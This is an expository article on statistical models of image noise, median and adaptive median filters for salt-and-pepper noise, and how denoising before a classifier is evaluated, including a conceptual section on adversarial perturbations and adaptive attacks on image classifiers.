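# Noise in digital images and denoising before classification: Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, median and wavelet filters, and their value under attack

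## Images, classifiers, and the difference between noise and attack

Image noise is random variation in the brightness or colour of a digital picture that has no counterpart in the scene. Every camera sensor adds some, most visibly in poor light, and errors in converting or transmitting the data add more. Denoising tries to recover the clean picture from the noisy one. For a long time, people denoised pictures for human viewers. Many pictures now go instead to a classifier, a program that names what an image shows, and engineers commonly denoise them first. Some researchers have also proposed denoising for the harder task of protecting classifiers from people who deliberately alter images to cause errors.

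### Pixels and scores

A digital image is an array of numbers. Each pixel in a grey-scale image holds one number, usually a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), because eight bits can store 256 levels. Each pixel in a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue. People who work with neural networks often divide the values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, and flatten the array into a list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey-scale image of h by w pixels as a list of hw numbers and a colour image as a list of 3hw. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is then a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

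A classifier is a function F that turns this list into one score for each class it can name. In most neural networks a final step rescales the raw scores so that each lies between 0 and 1 and together they sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest score:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

If an image scores 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", the label is "cat". A small change to the pixels moves the scores a little but usually doesn't change the label, which changes only when another class has the highest score. Accuracy is the share of test images that receive the correct label.

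### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Placing a denoiser D before the classifier F changes the system's output for an image x from F(x) to F(D(x)). *When Image Denoising Meets High-Level Vision Tasks* (2017) describes a typical experiment. The researchers added noise of four strengths to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, cleaned them with several denoisers, passed the results to a neural network and compared the accuracies.

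There is a reasonable argument that the denoiser D cannot help at all. A classifier given the noisy image x could apply D itself, so the best possible classifier of denoised images cannot beat the best possible classifier of noisy ones. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved a version of this for two classes and concluded that an engineer who knows how the images were degraded should train the classifier on degraded images and skip the restoration.

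A denoiser can help because real classifiers fall short of the best possible one. Often a network trained on clean photographs receives noisy ones, and the denoiser makes them more like the images it was trained on. But denoising can help even when training and test images carry the same noise. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied an idealised problem in which the points of two classes scatter around two centres. Their classifier estimates each centre from a limited number of labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. They proved that for any finite number of examples, some processing step lowers the error. The step they used projects the points into fewer dimensions while preserving the distance between the centres, so fewer noisy coordinates distort the estimates.

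Their formula gives an error of about 30% when the class centres are four standard deviations apart and there are 1,000 dimensions and ten examples per class. Projecting the data to 100 dimensions reduces the error to about 10%. An ideal classifier would err 2.3% of the time in either case, and both versions approach that figure with enough training examples, so the projection helps by making up for a shortage of data. It must also preserve the difference between the classes, which an ordinary noise filter is not guaranteed to do.

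### How to score a denoiser

Denoising research has its own yardstick, which makes no reference to classes. For a clean grey-scale image I with m rows and n columns, and an estimate K of it, the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(I_{ij}-K_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, restates it in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

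MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, either 255 or 1 depending on the scale. A typical error of 25 levels out of 255 gives an MSE of 625 and a PSNR of 20.2 decibels. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original, and halving the typical error adds about 6 decibels.

PSNR averages error over the whole image, so it ignores where the errors are. An error of 10 levels in every pixel and an error of 100 levels in 1% of the pixels both give an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 decibels. If that 1% covers the beak that distinguishes two species of gull, the label may well change in one case but not the other.

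Liu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed classifier, loosening the demand for fidelity to the original can lower the best error rate a restoration method can reach, and can never raise it. The theorem does not give the size of this trade-off, which has to be measured in experiments. In *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors*, Kim and Lee (2026) degraded photographs of birds with a mixture of distortions, of which noise was only one, restored them with seven methods, and trained a separate species classifier on each method's output.

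| Input to the classifier | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean originals | no error | 82.5 |
| Degraded, unrestored | 22.01 | 46.0 |
| SwinIR | 23.96 | 58.2 |
| TDSR | 23.22 | 54.9 |
| SR4IR | 22.71 | 63.8 |
| NOLA-IR (Kim and Lee's own) | 22.49 | 69.3 |
| EDTR | 21.75 | 67.2 |
| DiffBIR | 21.69 | 60.6 |
| RSRSSN | 20.69 | 61.3 |

The two methods with the highest PSNR produced the two lowest of the seven accuracies. RSRSSN's restored images had a lower PSNR than the degraded images, yet it led to higher accuracy than either of those methods. The accuracy gap between restored and unrestored images is harder to interpret, because only the classifiers for restored images started from weights trained on clean photographs.

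An older experiment suggests why PSNR and accuracy can disagree. In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017) simulated a phone camera in very dim light, which cut a network's accuracy from 80.2% on clean images to 45.5%. Non-local means, a filter that averages similar-looking patches, lowered accuracy further, to 32.2%. BM3D, a more elaborate filter that processes similar patches in groups, raised it slightly, to 47.4%. Both filters removed fine detail along with much of the grain. When Diamond and colleagues trained a denoiser jointly with the classifier, its output kept more noise and more detail and had a worse PSNR, but accuracy rose to 69.6%. Retraining the classifier alone on noisy images gave 64.5%, so most of that improvement does not need a denoiser.

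When the purpose is recognition, the right measure is performance on the recognition task, which *Restore What Matters* (2026) calls the gold standard for such cases. PSNR remains useful for comparing how closely filters restore the original image.

### Chance and design

Random noise from a sensor follows a statistical distribution, usually modelled as Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise, and does not depend on the classifier that later receives the image. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes from the classifier's behaviour to cause a mistake. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the resulting images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

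A toy classifier shows how much more an attack can do than random noise of the same size. Its input is 784 pixels, the size of a small picture of a handwritten digit, and its score is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either +1 or −1. If every pixel changes by 0.1, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. If an attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the sign of the weight, nothing cancels, and the score moves by 78.4, which is 28 times as much. This ratio grows as the square root of the number of pixels. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for this to be the main cause of their vulnerability to attack.

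Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on a small network trained to read digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on the 0-to-1 scale, caused no errors on the training images. Perturbations computed for that network made it misclassify all of them, although their typical size was only 0.058 per pixel. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

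Good performance against noise is weak evidence that a denoiser will work against attacks. Denoisers rely on regularities in random errors, such as the error in one pixel being independent of the error in the next, and an attacker has no reason to make changes that follow them.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

If an attacker could change an image without limit, they could replace a cat with a dog, and the classifier would be correct to label it a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, which limits how far the altered image may be from the original. There are three common ways to measure this distance. If a grey-scale image of three pixels is altered from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the changes are 0, +0.3 and −0.4.

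- L0 counts the pixels that changed, here 2.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.4.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 could not have made this change, but one with an L0 budget of 2 could have, and could also have made the same two pixels fully black or white. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once for L0 if any of its three values differs.

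The measures rank perturbations differently. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a distance of 1 in L0, L2 and L-infinity, and 1 is the largest possible L-infinity distance. Shifting every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 8 levels out of 255 is barely visible and gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.03, yet it changes all 50,176 pixels and gives an L2 distance of about 12. A perturbation budget therefore means little without the measure and the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three measures matches human perception exactly.

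Once the attack budget is fixed, accuracy is measured in two ways. Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed images that the system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within that budget. A better attack might succeed on images where the stated one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower limit.

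### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and training data. They can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the correct label less likely, and then change the image in many small steps while staying within the budget. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but can often submit images and see the predicted labels, sometimes with scores. They can also build a substitute network, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting images on the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. For example, they might know the architecture but not the trained weights.

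A denoiser adds another thing to know or not know. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a static adversary, who is unaware of any defence, from an adaptive adversary, who knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. In symbols, let L be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label y. Within the same budget around the original image, a static attack searches for the altered image x′ that gives the largest

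$$L\bigl(F(x'),\,y\bigr)$$

and an adaptive attack for the one that gives the largest

$$L\bigl(F(D(x')),\,y\bigr)$$

The only difference is the denoiser, D. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box, but black-box access can come close to the same thing, because an attacker who queries the complete system receives answers that already include the denoiser's effect, whether or not they know it is there. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) advise evaluators to include pre-processing in the attacked system whenever they can, and warn that reusing an "adaptive" attack built for an earlier defence is a common way to overrate a new one.

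If a static attack on a classifier F fails once a denoiser D is added, the denoiser may have removed the perturbation and would remove any other of that size. Or it may only have changed which perturbations work, so that one computed for F alone fails while another, no larger, would succeed against F and D together. Distinguishing these cases requires an adaptive attack with the same perturbation budget. For random noise, which is not chosen to cause errors, comparing accuracy with and without the denoiser is enough.

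## Statistical models of image noise

Several stages between the lens and the saved file each add a different kind of noise to a photograph. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements, one per pixel. While the shutter is open, each element turns light into electric charge. The camera amplifies each charge, converts it to a whole number and stores the numbers as a raw image. Ideally, these numbers are proportional to the light. Further processing turns the raw image into an ordinary picture.

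### Photons and the Poisson distribution

Light arrives as separate particles, photons, and even a perfectly steady lamp does not deliver them at regular intervals. Suppose an exposure consists of n very short moments, each with the same small chance, λ/n, of delivering a photon. The expected count is λ. The variance of the count, meaning its average squared distance from the expected value, is n · (λ/n) · (1 − λ/n), which approaches λ as the moments get shorter. In the limit the count N follows a Poisson distribution:

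$$P(N=k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The number of photons a pixel receives follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are both λ, so its standard deviation is √λ. This variation is called Poisson noise, or shot noise. A pixel that should receive 100 photons typically varies by about 10, and one that should receive 10,000 varies by about 100. The brighter pixel has ten times as much noise, but the noise is 1% of its signal instead of 10%. Photographs taken in poor light look grainy because the noise is larger relative to the signal.

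In *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018) used a phone sensor to photograph two bananas against a dark background thirty times with identical settings. They then computed the mean and standard deviation of each pixel across the raw images. The noise was much stronger in the bright parts of the scene than in the dark ones.

### Electronics and the Gaussian distribution

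A sensor produces some charge even in darkness, because heat releases electrons. The circuits that read out and amplify the charge add more errors. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent errors is approximately normally distributed, so engineers model this part of the noise as Gaussian, with a variance b that does not depend on the light. Astronomers reduce it by cooling their sensors, which is impractical in a phone.

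The two parts combine easily. Let x be the clean value of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a be the amount by which one detected electron raises that value. The expected number of electrons is then x/a. Multiplying a count by a multiplies its variance by a², so the shot noise has variance a² · x/a = ax. Variances of independent errors add, which gives the noisy value z:

$$z=aN+n,\qquad N\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(x/a),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,b)$$

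$$\mathrm{E}[z]=x,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[z]=ax+b$$

This is the Poisson-Gaussian model that Foi, Trimeche and colleagues (2008) proposed for raw images in *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single-Image Raw-Data*, and it remains the usual starting point. For the phone sensor in the banana experiment, at ISO 1250 (ISO controls amplification), Azzari and colleagues estimated a at 0.0043 and b at 0.000058, so about 230 electrons cover the range from black to white. At a mid-grey of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.047, and nearly all of it is shot noise. The electronics contribute more noise than the photons only in the deepest shadows, where x is below about 0.013.

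A Poisson distribution with a large mean looks much like a normal one, and the match is already fairly good at a mean of 5. Engineers therefore often replace the whole model with a Gaussian error of variance ax + b. Setting a to zero simplifies it again, so that every pixel i receives an independent error from the same distribution:

$$z_i=x_i+n_i,\qquad n_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Researchers usually use "Gaussian noise" to mean independent errors drawn from a zero-mean bell curve with the same standard deviation, sigma, at every pixel. They also call this noise white because it is equally strong in coarse and fine detail. Many classical filters assume it, and sigma is its only parameter. Azzari and colleagues object that the central limit theorem justifies only the bell shape, not the assumptions that errors are equally large everywhere and independent of one another. A sensor's shot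 noise already violates the assumption that errors are equally large everywhere.

### Clipping and the smaller errors

A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. The camera replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit:

$$\tilde z=\max(0,\min(1,z))$$

Clipping makes the noise look smaller near both ends of the brightness scale. In the thirty banana images, pixels with a mean of about 0.95 had a variance of 0.0024, but the formula ax + b gives about 0.0042 at that brightness.

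Clipping also shifts the average. When Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to a black pixel, the negative half of the errors become zero while the positive half remain, so the pixel's mean rises to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With σ at 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, black becomes on average a grey of 16. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels will recover that grey instead of the original black, however many pixels it averages.

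*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari et al., 2026) lists two more components. Row noise arises during readout and adds the same random offset to every pixel in a row, producing faint horizontal stripes. Quantization noise is the rounding error from converting a continuous voltage into whole numbers. For a step of size q, the error is uniformly distributed between −q/2 and q/2 and has a variance of q²/12. The phone sensor above stores 1,024 levels, so its rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, roughly 1/27 of that of the noise from its electronics.

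All these models assume that errors average to zero before clipping, which may not hold in very dark scenes. A camera subtracts a fixed black level, the value its sensor should output without light, but the true level drifts with temperature and exposure time, leaving an offset. Brightening a night photograph a hundredfold turns an offset of 0.1% of the range into one of 10%. If the offset differs between red, green and blue, the shadows take on a colour cast. Mohammadi and colleagues trained denoisers on synthetic noise of increasing realism. Adding row and quantization noise improved the results but did not remove the cast. Adding random black-level errors to the training images removed much of it, and training a separate network to estimate the offset and subtract it before denoising worked better still.

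### Calibrating a camera

Anyone with access to the camera can measure a and b directly. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, photographed an evenly lit poster board, out of focus so that its texture disappeared. They took pairs of raw images at many exposure times for each ISO setting, discarded those close to black or white, and subtracted one image of each pair from the other. The subtraction cancels any unevenness in the board or the lens and leaves only noise, with twice the noise variance of a single image. The noise variance should form a straight line when plotted against mean brightness, with slope a and intercept b. For the main camera of an iPhone 11 Pro at ISO 3200, the linear fit had an R² of 0.9995. They also took ten images in total darkness at each ISO setting to capture any noise the Gaussian term misses.

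In *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution*, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) calibrated phone cameras from Google, Samsung and Xiaomi in a similar way. They fitted separate values for each colour channel at each ISO setting they measured, and used a smooth curve to estimate the values at other settings.

A noise model can fit its calibration images well and still be misleading. Phones often store the manufacturer's values of a and b in their raw files, and Bhatt and Kaiser noticed that for the iPhone these stopped rising at high ISO settings, although more amplification should mean more noise. Their own calibration showed the same plateau. But when they photographed textured scenes with the same settings, they found plenty of noise that was missing from the pictures of the blank board. They concluded that the phone smooths uniform areas even in its raw data,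 so calibrating with a blank board, the standard target, underestimates the noise in textured scenes.

They corrected the model using the textured scenes and tested it with an existing denoising network. The network reached a PSNR of 25.9 dB on real noise from the iPhone's main camera, 31.2 dB on synthetic noise from the manufacturer's values, and 27.8 dB on noise from the corrected model. The manufacturer's values therefore overstated the network's performance by more than 5 dB, and even careful calibration left a gap of almost 2 dB. For one of the two Sony cameras they tested, a professional one, the correction made almost no difference.

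### Salt-and-pepper noise and its relatives

Some faults destroy a pixel's value altogether. A dead sensor element may read black or white in every picture, and an error in transmission or a faulty memory cell can corrupt one pixel and leave its neighbours intact. Salt-and-pepper noise is the simplest model of such damage. With noise density p, a pixel with clean value x on the 0-to-255 scale becomes

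$$z=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ 255 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

A program can easily find the pixels damaged by salt-and-pepper noise by looking for values of 0 and 255, though it will also pick up some pixels that really are black or white.

Real faults do not always set pixels to exactly 0 or 255. For example, a transmission error that flips the leading bit of an 8-bit value changes 100 to 228. Hosseini and Marvasti (2013), in *Fast restoration of natural images corrupted by high-density impulse noise*, describe two broader models. In the near-extreme model, damaged pixels take any value within a band of width m at either end of the scale, and the dark and bright bands may have different probabilities. Methods that look only for exact 0s and 255s fail on this noise. In random-valued impulse noise, a damaged pixel can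 take any value from 0 to 255. If the true value is 128, about one damaged pixel in six falls within 20 levels of it, and these pixels are hard to distinguish from ordinary texture, which can easily vary by that much.

Hosseini and Marvasti detect damaged values using entropy, a measure of how evenly an image's pixels are spread over the grey levels. Their nine test photographs averaged 7.25 bits out of a possible 8. Salt-and-pepper noise moves pixels to two grey levels, and at a density of 80% it would reduce the entropy of such an image to about 3 bits. Their program repeatedly removes the grey level that agrees worst with its surroundings until the entropy is back above 6 bits. This works when the damage is limited to certain values. Random-valued noise with all levels equally likely raises the entropy of a typical photograph, so the method would stop after removing one grey level.

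### Two kinds of noise with the same PSNR

Consider a uniform grey area with the value 128 and salt-and-pepper noise of density 0.1. One pixel in twenty turns black, an error of 128, and one in twenty turns white, an error of 127. The expected squared error is

$$0.05\,(128^2+127^2)\approx 1{,}626$$

which corresponds to a PSNR of 16 dB. Gaussian noise with a sigma of 40.3 has the same expected squared error and so the same PSNR, but it damages the image in a very different way.

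| Uniform area of value 128 | Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.1 | Gaussian, sigma = 40.3 |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 16 dB | 16 dB |
| Pixels within 5 levels of the true value | 90% | about 10% |
| Pixels wrong by more than 100 levels | 10% | about 1% |

Salt-and-pepper noise leaves nine pixels in ten unchanged, so a filter that can find the damaged pixels can repair them from intact neighbours. Gaussian noise changes almost every pixel, and a filter cannot tell which ones are still close to their true values. It can only combine many pixels, whose errors may cancel.

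The tie also depends on brightness. On a black area, salt-and-pepper noise of the same density gives a PSNR of 13 dB, because every white pixel is wrong by 255. The same Gaussian noise gives 19 dB there, because clipping removes all the negative errors.

### Noise in a finished photograph

Most classifiers receive finished photographs, in which the camera's processing has already changed the noise. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes the usual sequence. After correcting the black level, the camera denoises the raw data, scales the three colours to suit the lighting, mixes them to obtain standard colours, and compresses the range of brightness. During this sequence it also has to fill in missing colours, because each sensor element sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement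 via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) describes how the camera interpolates the other two from nearby pixels.

Interpolation makes errors correlated. If a missing green value is the average of two measured neighbours whose errors are independent and have variance σ², its error has variance σ²/2 and a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.7, with each neighbour's error. Mixing colours similarly spreads errors in one colour to the others. Correlated errors weaken any filter that works by averaging. The average of nine independent errors has a third of their standard deviation, but averaging barely reduces errors that are nearly the same.

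Compressing the brightness range changes where the noise is strongest. A common approximation raises each value to the power 1/2.2, which stretches the shadows and squeezes the highlights. In the raw data of Azzari and colleagues' phone sensor, the noise at a brightness of 0.5 is almost three times as strong as at 0.05. After compression, the noise is stronger at the darker value, with a standard deviation of about 10 levels out of 255, compared with 8 at the brighter one. In-camera denoising complicates this further because it may smooth a clear sky thoroughly and leave grass untouched.

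Azzari and colleagues found that noise in the raw data from the same phone sensor was about equally strong in coarse and fine detail, which is close to what independent errors would produce. The noise in finished phone pictures is different, as Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026) showed in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*. They built a noise model from SIDD, a collection of clean and noisy smartphone images, and tested the effect of removing parts of it. When they removed all links between neighbouring pixels, the model's error in spatial correlation rose almost sevenfold. When they kept the correlations but replaced the measured distribution of errors at each brightness with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, two measures of mismatch more than doubled. The real errors were lopsided and included more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

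Those measurements depend on the collection's clean images, and Mohammadi and colleagues found colour errors in them. Nocerino, Colantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification*, avoided this problem by describing noise with thirteen statistics computed from the noisy image alone. They compared real smartphone images from the same collection with a calibration set of synthetic noise, including Gaussian, Poisson, impulse and striped types. Their test flagged 90% of the real image blocks as unlike anything in the calibration set, but only 7% of the synthetic-noise images held out of that set.

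Nocerino and colleagues chose among ten classical filters by finding the most similar synthetic example. Because of the mismatch, this did 3.3 dB worse on real noise than always using the filter that had done best on the synthetic images overall. Adding 320 examples of real noise recovered most of the loss. *LiteKD-Net* (2026) instead adds leakage between neighbouring pixels to a simulated sensor, so that the denoiser trains on correlated errors.

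Researchers testing classifiers often add independent Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise to finished photographs. This lets them control the amount of noise exactly and compare each noisy image with a perfectly clean original. The results are good evidence about those kinds of noise, but weaker evidence about pictures taken with a real camera in the dark.

### Estimating the noise from one image

Many denoisers require an estimate of the noise strength, which often has to come from the noisy image alone. Separating noise from texture is difficult. Foi and colleagues' method smooths the image, then uses the result to group pixels that appear to share the same clean value. Any remaining variation within a group should be noise. The method calculates a mean and standard deviation for each group, then looks for the a and b that make these pairs most likely, allowing for clipping. If the noise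 is plainly Gaussian and only sigma is unknown, a simpler method is to estimate sigma from the image's finest wavelet coefficients.

Azzari and colleagues obtained a quite accurate curve from a single image, one of the banana photographs, but the method can also fail badly. Bähler, El Helou and colleagues (2022), in *PoGaIN*, tested it on 62,500 images with synthetic noise, where the true value of *a* ranged from 0.01 to 1. The squared error in *a* was below 0.0006 in three quarters of the cases, but the average was more than 3,000 because a small number of estimates were extremely inaccurate. Their own method, which also uses the clean original, had an average squared error of 0.000003. Clean originals are available in a laboratory but seldom in practical use, so a system that estimates noise automatically needs some check against implausible values.

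Correlation between neighbouring errors can make an estimator understate the noise. Many estimators use differences between neighbouring pixels, because subtraction removes most of the scene. If the errors are independent, the difference has variance 2σ², and halving it gives the noise variance σ². If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.7, as in the interpolation example, the variance of the difference is only 2σ²(1 − 0.7) = 0.6σ². An estimator that assumes independence would then put the standard deviation at about 0.55σ, and a filter set to that strength would leave much of the noise in the picture.

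## How the median filter removes salt-and-pepper noise

The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels in a small window around it. Suppose one pixel in a dark grey patch has turned white:

$$\begin{pmatrix}52&54&51\\55&255&53\\50&56&54\end{pmatrix}$$

In order, the nine values are 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 54, 55, 56 and 255. The fifth, 54, becomes the new value of the centre pixel, which is close to the average of its eight neighbours, 53. A mean filter would use the average of all nine values, 75.6, which is more than 22 levels too bright. It would also turn the white dot into a grey blot of nine pixels, because the white pixel belongs to nine overlapping windows.

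The median does not depend on how far the outlier lies from the rest. If the centre pixel were 57 instead of 255, the median would still be 54.

### How often the window fails

Consider a uniform patch of value 128 with salt-and-pepper noise of density p. In sorted order the black pixels come first, then the intact ones, then the white ones. The fifth value is therefore 128 unless at least five of the nine pixels are black or at least five are white. Each pixel turns white with probability p/2, independently of the others, so the number of white pixels follows a binomial distribution, and so does the number of black ones. A window of nine cannot hold five of each, so the two probabilities add:

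$$P_{\text{fail}}=2\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\left(\frac p2\right)^k\left(1-\frac p2\right)^{9-k}$$

For a 5×5 window the sum runs from 13 to 25.

| Noise density p | 3×3 window fails | 5×5 window fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 61% |

Salt-and-pepper noise turns half the damaged pixels black and half white, so at any density p below 1, each colour takes up less than half of a typical window. A large enough window can therefore recover a uniform patch from almost any amount of this noise. If every damaged pixel turned white, this would work only for p below 0.5.

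Each failure on mid-grey is an error of about 127.5 levels, so we can estimate the PSNR from the failure rate. For a 3×3 window, the estimate is 16.1 dB at p = 0.5, 10.7 dB at 0.7 and 7.2 dB at 0.9. Hosseini and Marvasti ran a plain median filter, probably with a 3×3 window, on Lena, a portrait long used as a test image. They measured 15.3, 10.0 and 6.6 dB, so this simple model accounts for most of the error at high densities.

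At low densities the model overestimates how well the filter works. It predicts 33.5 dB at p = 0.2, but Shrestha (2014), in *Image Denoising Using New Adaptive Based Median Filter*, measured 28.9 dB on Lena with a 3×3 window. Two reasons are that the filter removes fine detail even where there is no noise, and that it fails more easily near edges. Suppose a pixel of value 200 lies just beside a straight edge, so that its window contains six pixels of 200 and three of 50. Without noise the median is 200, and the pixel keeps its value. But if two of the six bright pixels turn black, the median is 50, and the pixel takes the value from the other side of the edge. At p = 0.2 this happens about 9% of the time, roughly fifty times the failure rate on a flat patch.

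### The price of a larger window

A 3×3 window centred on a line one pixel wide holds three pixels of the line and six of the background, so the median erases the line. A line two pixels wide survives, but a 5×5 window erases both lines because even the wider one fills only ten of its 25 places. The median also removes corners. The corner pixel of a bright square has only four bright pixels in its 3×3 window, counting itself, so it turns dark. The 5×5 filter removes three pixels from each corner.

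HosseinKhani, Hajabdollahi and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Real-Time Removal of Impulse Noise in Medical Images*, compared the two window sizes on 124 magnetic resonance scans:

| Noise density | 3×3 median (dB) | 5×5 median (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.3 | 30.2 |
| 10% | 33.2 | 30.0 |
| 15% | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| 20% | 28.5 | 29.6 |

The result for the larger window hardly changes as noise increases, because nearly all of its error comes from lost detail. The smaller window is 4 dB better at the lowest noise level but becomes worse at 20% noise, when the noise it fails to remove begins to outweigh the detail it preserves.

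At still higher noise densities, the benefits of a large window clearly outweigh its drawbacks. In *Salt-and-Pepper Noise Removal by Median-type Noise Detectors and Detail-preserving Regularization*, Chan, Ho and Nikolova (2004) chose the best window size for each noise density. At 70% noise, their plain median filter reached 23.2 dB on Lena, compared with Hosseini and Marvasti's 10.0 dB.

### Letting the window grow

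A fixed window has to be large enough for the worst-damaged part of the image, and then it blurs everything else. The adaptive median filter of Hwang and Haddad (1995), in *Adaptive Median Filters*, enlarges the window only where the small one has failed. In the version that Chan and colleagues set out, it does the following for every pixel:

1. Start with a 3×3 window and find its smallest, middle and largest values.
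2. If the median lies strictly between the smallest and the largest, go to step 4. Otherwise the median may itself be noise, so widen the window by two pixels and repeat the test.
3. If the window would exceed a set maximum, output the last median and move to the next pixel.
4. If the centre pixel lies strictly between the smallest and largest values, keep it. Otherwise replace it with the median.

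Step 2 catches the failures counted above, since a median of 0 or 255 is always the smallest or largest value in its window. Step 4 protects intact pixels, so a thin grey line can now survive among damaged neighbours. But if a window contains no noise, step 4 also replaces an intact pixel that is the brightest or darkest in it. Chan and colleagues therefore treat a pixel as damaged only if it is also exactly 0 or 255. On the Lena image with 70% noise, this test flagged about 70.2% of the pixels.

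The filter still needs a maximum window size. Hwang and Haddad found a window 5 pixels wide adequate at a noise density of 30%, but needed 11 pixels at 70%. Chan and colleagues allowed windows up to 17×17 at densities from 70% to 80%, and up to 39×39 from 85% to 90%. On a uniform patch with 90% noise, a 39×39 median fails at only about one pixel in 10,000. But in a real photograph, a window that wide may cover several objects, and the median may come from a different object from the pixel being replaced.

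### Detecting first and repairing afterwards

Filters that first look for suspect pixels and change only those are called switching or decision-based filters. The adaptive median filter is one of them. Shrestha describes another that keeps a fixed window. If the centre pixel lies strictly between the smallest and largest values in the window, the filter leaves it alone. If not, the filter uses the median, provided that the median is not itself an impulse. If the median is also an impulse, it copies the pixel to the left, which it has already processed. At high densities it may copy the same value several times in a row, which produces horizontal streaks. Shrestha's own variant first enlarges the window and copies the neighbour only as a last resort. On Lena, the filters reached these PSNRs in decibels:

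| Noise density | Plain 3×3 median | Adaptive median | Decision-based | Shrestha's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 44.9 |
| 20% | 28.9 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 15.2 | 28.9 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| 70% | not tested | 23.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| 90% | not tested | 11.9 | 19.6 | 22.3 |

At 5% noise, the plain median filter almost never fails, but the decision-based filter still gains more than 10 dB over it because it leaves intact pixels alone. The adaptive filter collapses at 90% noise, probably because its maximum window is too small. Chan and colleagues used windows of up to 39×39 and obtained 21.1 dB on the same picture at the same noise density.

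Once a filter has identified the damaged pixels, it can also drop them before it takes the median. This matters when a window contains more black pixels than white ones, or the reverse. If it holds four black pixels, five intact ones and no white ones, the ordinary median is the darkest intact value, not the middle one. Sathua, Dash and Behera (2017), in *Removal of Salt and Pepper noise from Gray-Scale and Color Images*, drop every pixel with a value of 0 or 255 and widen the window until the number of intact pixels is at least the window's width in pixels. In their worked example, the 3×3 window around a white pixel has only two intact values, 123 and 134, and the 5×5 window has three. The 7×7 window has eleven, and their median, 118, replaces the white pixel's value. The ordinary 3×3 median would have been 123, because the window's four black and three white pixels make 123 the fifth of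 its nine values in order.

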